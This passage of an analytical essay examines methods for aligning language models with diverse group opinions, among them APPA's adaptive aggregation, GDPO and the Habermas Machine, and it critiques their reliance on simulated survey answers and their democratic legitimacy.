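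$$h_g^{t} = 0.8\,h_g^{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_g^{\,t}, \qquad \alpha_g^{t} = \frac{e^{(1-h_g^{t-1})/0.1}}{\sum_{j} e^{(1-h_j^{t-1})/0.1}}$$

A group whose history is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. The reward for an answer with group scores r is then

$$R = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

where N is the number of groups. The exponents are small, so this behaves much like a weighted average. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, with a fairness index of at least 0.99, the server goes back to a plain average.

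Suppose 80% of groups A and B and 40% of group C would say yes to a question, and the predictor gets all three right. If this were the only question, the three rules would lead to these answers:

| Rule | Model's answer (share saying yes) | Score with A and B | Score with C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive weights | about 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

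Averaging favors the majority. If the model kept giving that answer under the adaptive rule, C's history would level off near 0.6, and A's and B's near 1. C would then have about 96% of the weight, which would pull the answer down. When the answer falls to about 0.69, the fairness index reaches 0.99 and the rule returns to the plain average.

### What the adaptive weights achieved

Srewa's team tested the three rules on three small models. In one task the model wrote shares, and in the other it ranked the options. These are some of the scores for the worst-served group:

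| Task and model | Untrained | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Shares, countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Shares, US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.658 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Ranking, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking, US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |

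The abstract reports an improvement of up to 28% over averaging, which matches the fourth row (0.359 to 0.461). But averaging had left the worst-served country with a lower score than the untrained model did, and APPA's gain over the untrained model there is 6%. When Gemma wrote shares, APPA beat averaging by 2% to 4%.

Another odd result is that APPA beat averaging on the average score in all three country tests with shares (0.861 compared with 0.839 for Gemma). The average rule trains the model on exactly that score, so another rule can do better only if training under the average rule fell short of its goal, or by luck on the test questions. Some of APPA's advantage may therefore come from smoother training rather than a fairer compromise. The results have no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage is chance.

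An earlier comparison by the same team found smaller differences between the rules. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Gemma-2-2B on the country data under the average, minimum and maximum rules and a first version of the adaptive weights. With the Wasserstein reward, the average distance from the targets was 0.03 for the maximum rule and 0.05 for the other three. The worst-served group's distance was 0.06 or 0.07 under all four.

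The adaptive weights probably had no effect in that test, because this version went back to plain averaging at a fairness index of 0.9 and the model's index was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. The results are consistent with this. For example, on one measure of how well the model ordered the options for the worst-served group, the adaptive and average rules both scored 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the minimum rule and 0.43 for the maximum.

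In the ranking task, with the reward the paper recommends, the adaptive rule had the best average score (0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging) but a slightly lower worst-group score (0.45, compared with 0.47). The paper's text reports 0.61 as the worst-group score, but its table gives that figure as the average. The printed formula for the Wasserstein reward is also the distance itself, for which lower is better. If the code used that formula, the "minimum" rule would have followed the best-served group. This evidence alone isn't enough to choose a rule.

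### Simulated answers as ground truth

All of these scores measure closeness to the simulator. According to APPA's appendices, the predictor supplies the targets for both training and the final evaluation, and the earlier comparison uses the same setup. The test questions are new to the trained model, but neither paper compares the model's answers with real survey shares, even where those exist.

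Suppose a group is truly split 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and the simulator predicts 70/30. With the Wasserstein similarity, two possible answers from the trained model would score as follows:

| Model's answer | Score against the simulator | Score against the real group |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 70/30 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A model that starts with the right answer loses it in training, yet the evaluation records an improvement of 0.20. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the error would be hard to notice even if the evaluation used real shares, because the 70/30 answer would still score 0.97. A simulator error of 20 points lowers that score by 0.03, about as much as APPA gained over averaging for Gemma's worst-served country.

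The circularity can also defeat the purpose of the adaptive weights, because the group that the simulator misrepresents most can look well served. Suppose 70% of people in groups A and B would say yes but only 30% in group C, and the simulator predicts 60% for C. This kind of error is likely because a predictor with little context stays close to the average of its training groups. If the model gives 70%, C's simulated score is 0.90 and its real score is 0.60. The fairness index from the simulated scores is 0.998, so the server uses the plain average and C gets no extra weight. With the real scores, the index would be 0.955, and C's weight would eventually be about 55 times that of each other group.

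The damage has a limit, which a builder can calculate. For any true distance d, such as the Wasserstein distance,

$$\big|\,d(M,R) - d(M,S)\,\big| \;\le\; d(S,R)$$

where M is the trained model's answer, S the simulator's prediction and R the real distribution. In words, the score against the simulator can be wrong by at most the simulator's own error. For the US groups, Gemma's worst-group score under APPA was 0.84. If the predictor were 0.06 away from the survey for that group, which is roughly the average error of the original GPO on such groups, the real score could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.90. The three rules differ by only 0.02 there, so the results can't show which of them serves real groups best.

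A builder can keep some real survey shares out of both the predictor and the training, then score the finished model on them. Where real shares exist for a training question, they should also replace the simulated target. The simulated shares need to be accurate for each group separately, because a good average can hide poor accuracy for the group the method is meant to protect.

### Training a model to express a range of opinions

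APPA's model outputs numbers, but chatbots mostly write sentences. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), for making a model's written replies vary as much as a group's opinions do. GDPO takes its targets from real survey shares, so it avoids the circularity.

It addresses a weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies where someone preferred one to the other. Suppose 70% of a group prefers reply A and 30% prefers reply B. DPO then minimises

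$$-0.7 \ln \sigma(z) - 0.3 \ln \sigma(-z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where z is the change in the log-odds of A over B, multiplied by a constant β. The minimum is at σ(z) = 0.7, or z ≈ 0.85. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds have to change by about 8.5. A model that was equally likely to write either reply would end up writing A about 4,800 times as often as B. That makes sense if the 30% are mistakes by people who share the majority's taste, but not if they are a minority with a different view.

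GDPO has the model state a belief b before it writes a reply y to the question x:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\; p(y \mid b, x)$$

One part of the loss moves the model's probability for each belief towards the share of the group that held it in the survey. The other part is ordinary DPO conditioned on the belief, so replies that suit supporters are no longer ranked against replies that suit opponents. In one example, 56% of a group thought the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change and 8% a "very bad job", so the model should write a scathing reply about one time in twelve.

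Yao and colleagues trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. With Pythia-2.8B, a small model trained only to predict text, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from US opinion was 0.122 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. The pattern was the same for the other two countries. In a test on Amazon film reviews, where the star rating served as the belief, GDPO also came closest to the real spread of ratings.

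The written replies were less convincing than the stated beliefs. GPT-4o classified only 57% to 59% of them as containing the opinion that the model had just stated, so the range of opinion in the text may differ from the range that GDPO calibrates. But the models are small and old, and they were trained on replies written by GPT-3.5, so a newer model might do much better. Anyone using the method should classify the finished replies, as well as the stated beliefs, and compare the share expressing each opinion with the survey.

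### The Habermas Machine: predicting rankings before people vote

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It uses simulated opinions to prepare options, and real people then choose between them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

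Participants, typically five, each write a short paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, and another, the *personalized reward model*, uses each participant's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. The participants rank the statements it selects and write criticisms of the winner. The system then repeats the process to produce revised statements, and the participants vote a final time.

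In 75 groups, one extra person served as mediator and was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the team controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. In three more sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

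According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated vote contributed most to people's endorsement. The small reward model, trained on real participants' preferences, also predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model.

This use needs individual fidelity, but only for rankings. If the predictions are wrong, people get a worse set of statements to choose from, and their votes and criticisms reveal at least part of the problem within minutes. But they can't reveal a good statement that the simulated vote removed. According to the essay, the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case it would repeatedly drop statements those people would have liked. One way to check would be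 to show participants a few randomly chosen candidates alongside the predicted winners.

### Survey gaps, pretests and campaign focus groups

APPA's predictor fills empty cells in a table of groups and questions, and a pollster might want to do the same to compare countries. The comparison needs accurate shares for each cell and the right differences between groups. The pollster can hide some known cells, predict them and compare the errors with those of a simple estimate, such as the question's average plus the country's usual difference from the average. But this test is too easy if the gaps aren't random. If interviewers skipped a question in countries where it was too sensitive, the known cells come from countries where people could answer freely. Predicted cells also need a label in the published table, or the next team may train a simulator on them as if they were survey results.

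Pretesting a questionnaire requires less accuracy. The survey designer wants to know which questions will divide people and which will get nearly the same answer from everyone, so ranking the questions by how much they divide people matters more than predicting the exact shares. The Baltimore test suggests that simulators can help with this, but they are a poor way to find confusing questions. Simulated respondents tend to be too well informed and rarely answer "don't know", so they may easily answer a question that confuses half the public. Interviews with a few real people will identify such questions more reliably.

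Political campaigns have a stronger temptation to replace people, because focus groups are slow and an election date doesn't move. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when a party may use simulated ones. If the party wants to understand how voters form and defend their views in conversation, the answer is never. Simulated participants are too agreeable and drift out of character, and minority views tend to disappear. If the party wants to compare messages, the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do:

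| Use of the result | Least that the rules require |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | personas from a prompt, with or without voter data |
| Limited, reversible choices such as scheduling | simulations built on voter data, with a check against real people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | simulations calibrated with people, then live groups or experiments before anything runs |

In the paper's invented example, a party has three messages for swing voters. A simulation built on past survey answers ranks the messages and predicts little interest in the third. The party then holds three live groups before investing further.

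To choose between messages, a party needs to rank them correctly, not predict exact percentages. Prolific's study suggests that a simulator can pick the favourite while getting the distribution badly wrong. The rules grade a simulation by the kind of data behind it, but the digital twins showed that detailed data doesn't guarantee accuracy. I expect a party would learn more by simulating a few past messages whose results it already knows.

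Novelli and colleagues also worry that a faction within the party could rerun a cheap simulation until it gets the result it wants. If chance alone favours a message in one run out of five, ten runs will produce at least one favourable result 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them would prevent this. Over time, strategists who rarely hold live groups may also lose the skill of interpreting them, and they won't be able to recover it in the middle of a campaign.

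### A predicted opinion is not an expressed one

People could object even to a perfectly accurate simulator. If someone could predict every vote in an election without error, few people would accept the prediction in place of the election, because voting is also how citizens give a government its authority and hold it to account. A person who answers ten survey questions has agreed to answer only those ten. If a simulator supplies an eleventh answer, that person can't refuse to answer, object to the question or change their mind.

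People's opinions also change when someone consults them. In Tessler's experiments, members of a group moved closer together after the mediated discussion, so a prediction of their initial views would have been wrong about their final ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM in response to those experiments, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

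In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a set of interviews, the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley fears that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. If people adjusted their views to match what they heard, later surveys would seem to confirm the AI's predictions.

One reply from people who build or defend these systems, made in the Knight Institute essay, is to leave the decision with the participants. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings only to choose what to show them, and a later version could display its predictions for people to correct, or ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. The essay also argues that a small discussion disadvantages the affected people who don't take part, and that software could include many more of them. Another reply is that the alternatives are flawed too. Stromer-Galley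 herself says that human focus groups left out both the poor and the rich and included too many educated, middle-class people, though she thinks AI represents the public even less well.

The last reply is a better argument for improving sampling than for simulation, since a biased focus group at least contains people who can say something unexpected. The first reply is much stronger, but it holds only when the people concerned get the final say. In APPA they never do, because the predictor's target goes straight into training and no member of the group finds out what opinion the predictor attributed to them. Srewa's team could reply that the usual alternative is to train on one pooled set of preferences, in which a minority may hardly count. That is a fair defence of including simulated groups, but it doesn't give the trained model authority to speak for the real ones. A developer who wants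 to claim that authority could take the questions that divide the groups most, show a sample of each group the predicted distributions, ask for their own answers, and retrain on those.
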